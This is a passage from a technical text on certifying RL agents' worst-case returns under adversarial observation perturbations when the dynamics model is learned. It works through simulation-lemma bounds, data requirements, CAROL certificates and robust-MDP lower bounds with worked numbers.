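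For a given attack ν, let V_p and V_m be the agent's values under the true dynamics and under the model. The rewards cancel when we subtract one Bellman equation from the other, leaving

V_p(s) − V_m(s) = γ Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) { Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [V_p(s′) − V_m(s′)] + Σₛ′ [p(s′|s, a) − m(s′|s, a)] V_m(s′) }

Let D be the largest difference between V_p and V_m in any state. The first sum over s′ is at most D in size, because it is an average of such differences. The second moves at most a share η of the probability between states whose values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so it is at most η/(1 − γ). Therefore D ≤ γD + γη/(1 − γ), which gives

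D ≤ γη/(1 − γ)²

The bound holds for every attack, so the worst-case values also differ by at most D. Under the attack that is worst in the model, the agent's value in the true environment is at most D above its value in the model. The worst-case value in the true environment is no higher than the value under this attack, so it is at most D above the model's worst-case value. The same argument with the two environments swapped shows that the model's worst-case value is at most D above the true one.

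At γ = 0.99, an error of η = 0.001 can move the worst-case value by up to 9.9 on a scale of 100. This is the classic simulation lemma, applied to an attacked policy. The refinement by Lobel and Parr, which the third section adapted to changes in the policy, replaces the bound with 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − η)):

| Model error η, at γ = 0.99 | Simple bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
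| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Errors in the rewards matter much less, since an error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the simple bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that any improvement has to come from a better way of learning the model, not from a sharper analysis.

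Establishing that η is as small as 0.001 takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a given action in a given state leads to a disaster with probability at most 0.001, an evaluator needs 2,995 tries without a disaster. With 10,000 states and 5 actions, doing this for every state-action pair takes about 150 million transitions.

Total variation distance is also a poor measure for continuous dynamics without randomness. A model that is always off by a millimetre never predicts the car's exact position, so its distance from the truth is 1, the maximum. A limit on the physical error is more useful. If the car's next position can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2 centimetres, the reachability limit becomes 0.5r + 0.17, and the car's maximum distance from the centre rises from 30 to 34 centimetres. The steering keeps correcting deviations caused by the model's errors and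 the attacker, but in a system that amplifies small errors, the maximum would rise much more.

### States that only an attack reaches

Applying the equation for V_p − V_m repeatedly shows that, for a given attack, the total difference is a discounted sum of one-step errors along runs in the true environment. Errors in states and actions that those runs never visit don't affect it. But to trust a lower bound on the worst-case return, the evaluator needs a model that is accurate along the runs that the true worst attack produces, and nobody knows those runs in advance.

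An ordinary log may contain almost no evidence of a model's error after wrong actions. A model of the fuse machine learned from clean runs could leave out the fuse and still have an average error of 0 on the log. Its error after a wrong press would be 1, and solving the model would give the plain machine's worst-case return.

Chen and colleagues bound how far an attack can shift the distribution of visited states. If r_max is the largest change to any coordinate of the observation, the total variation distance between the clean and attacked distributions is at most

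γ L_P L_π r_max / (2(1 − γ))

L_π measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in its observation, and L_P measures how strongly the next state reacts to a change in the action. At γ = 0.99, once the product L_P L_π r_max passes about 0.02, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees any overlap. The researchers add that continuous control tasks often violate the smoothness assumption behind the bound.

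A wrong model can still help to find attacks. If the evaluator takes the attack that is worst under the model and runs it in the real environment, the measured return is a valid upper bound on the worst-case return, however bad the model is. Only the lower bound's validity depends on the model's accuracy. The attacked runs also provide data from states missing from the clean log, although a different attack may reach states that are still not covered.

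### Guarantees relative to learned dynamics

Yang and colleagues certify agents with a model that they learn alongside the policy. Their method, CAROL, surrounds each state with a box that contains every state the attacker could have caused. At each step, it widens the box by the observation budget, passes it through the policy and the model, and widens the result by the model's measured error. The lowest reward in each box gives a lower bound on the return of that run, and averaging over N sampled runs gives an estimate R̂. The measured error limit fails with probability δ_E at each step. With confidence 1 − δ, the true worst-case return over T steps is then at least

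R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ] C

Here Var is the variance of the sampled lower bounds and C is a constant. In the experiments δ_E was 0.1, so the factor in front of C is 0.65 after ten steps and 0.88 after twenty. Yang and colleagues report R̂ as the certified return, without the two subtractions.

CAROL gave higher certified returns than the other training methods, but only over short horizons. It could no longer give a good bound for Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20, and a full run lasts 1,000. The certificates also assumed an attack budget of 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than the budgets used in training. At the full training budget, the agents held up well against MAD, with Ant's return falling only from 5,697 to 5,362, but MAD doesn't plan ahead.

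The theorem assumes that the limit on the model's error is equally reliable in every state. Measuring the error on recorded transitions supports that limit only for states like the recorded ones. An attack that leads the agent to other states could therefore break the guarantee without violating any limit that the evaluator checked.

Shen and Chou train the model itself to be easy to verify. During training, they penalize the size of the reachable sets as well as prediction errors. The resulting models predicted almost as well as ordinary ones and had much tighter sets. In tests on a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, these sets were close to the spread of sampled runs under the true dynamics.

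Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. The penalty also favors models that damp errors, whether or not the real system does. A model of the fuse machine that leaves out the fuse has smaller reachable sets than a correct one, so small sets are not evidence that the model is accurate. They suggest adding a calibrated bound on the model's error to the sets, for instance from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error margins from held-out data. These margins would cover an attack only if the held-out data resembled the attacked runs.

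### One worst case over dynamics and observations

Instead of adding a correction afterwards, the evaluator can include the uncertainty about the dynamics in the worst case. Lin and colleagues do so when they treat the disturbances and the estimation errors as a single adversary. In a finite model, let 𝒫(s, a) be a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones. The equation becomes

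Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The inner minimum is often easy to compute. If 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution within total variation distance η of the model and the reward doesn't depend on s′, the worst choice moves a total probability of η from the best next states to the worst one. The solution is a valid lower bound, but it may be pessimistic because it lets the dynamics change from step to step, while the true dynamics are fixed but unknown. Allowing history-dependent errors, as Kraske and colleagues do, is pessimistic for fixed sensor faults in the same way.

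The sets can be small where data are plentiful and large where they are thin. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether a machine has a fuse, and the log contains 10,000 correct presses, no wrong ones and no blown fuse. With 95% confidence, a correct press blows a fuse with probability at most 0.0003. The log doesn't limit the probability for a wrong press, so the evaluator has to assume that it always does. If the attacker can cause a wrong press with probability 0.01, then

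Ṽ = 0.99 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.9997 × Ṽ)

which gives a guarantee of 49.0 whichever machine it is. If the log also contained 1,000 wrong presses without a blown fuse, the limit for a wrong press would fall to 0.003 and the guarantee would rise to 95.9, close to the plain machine's true value of 99. A million more correct presses would have raised it only to 49.7.
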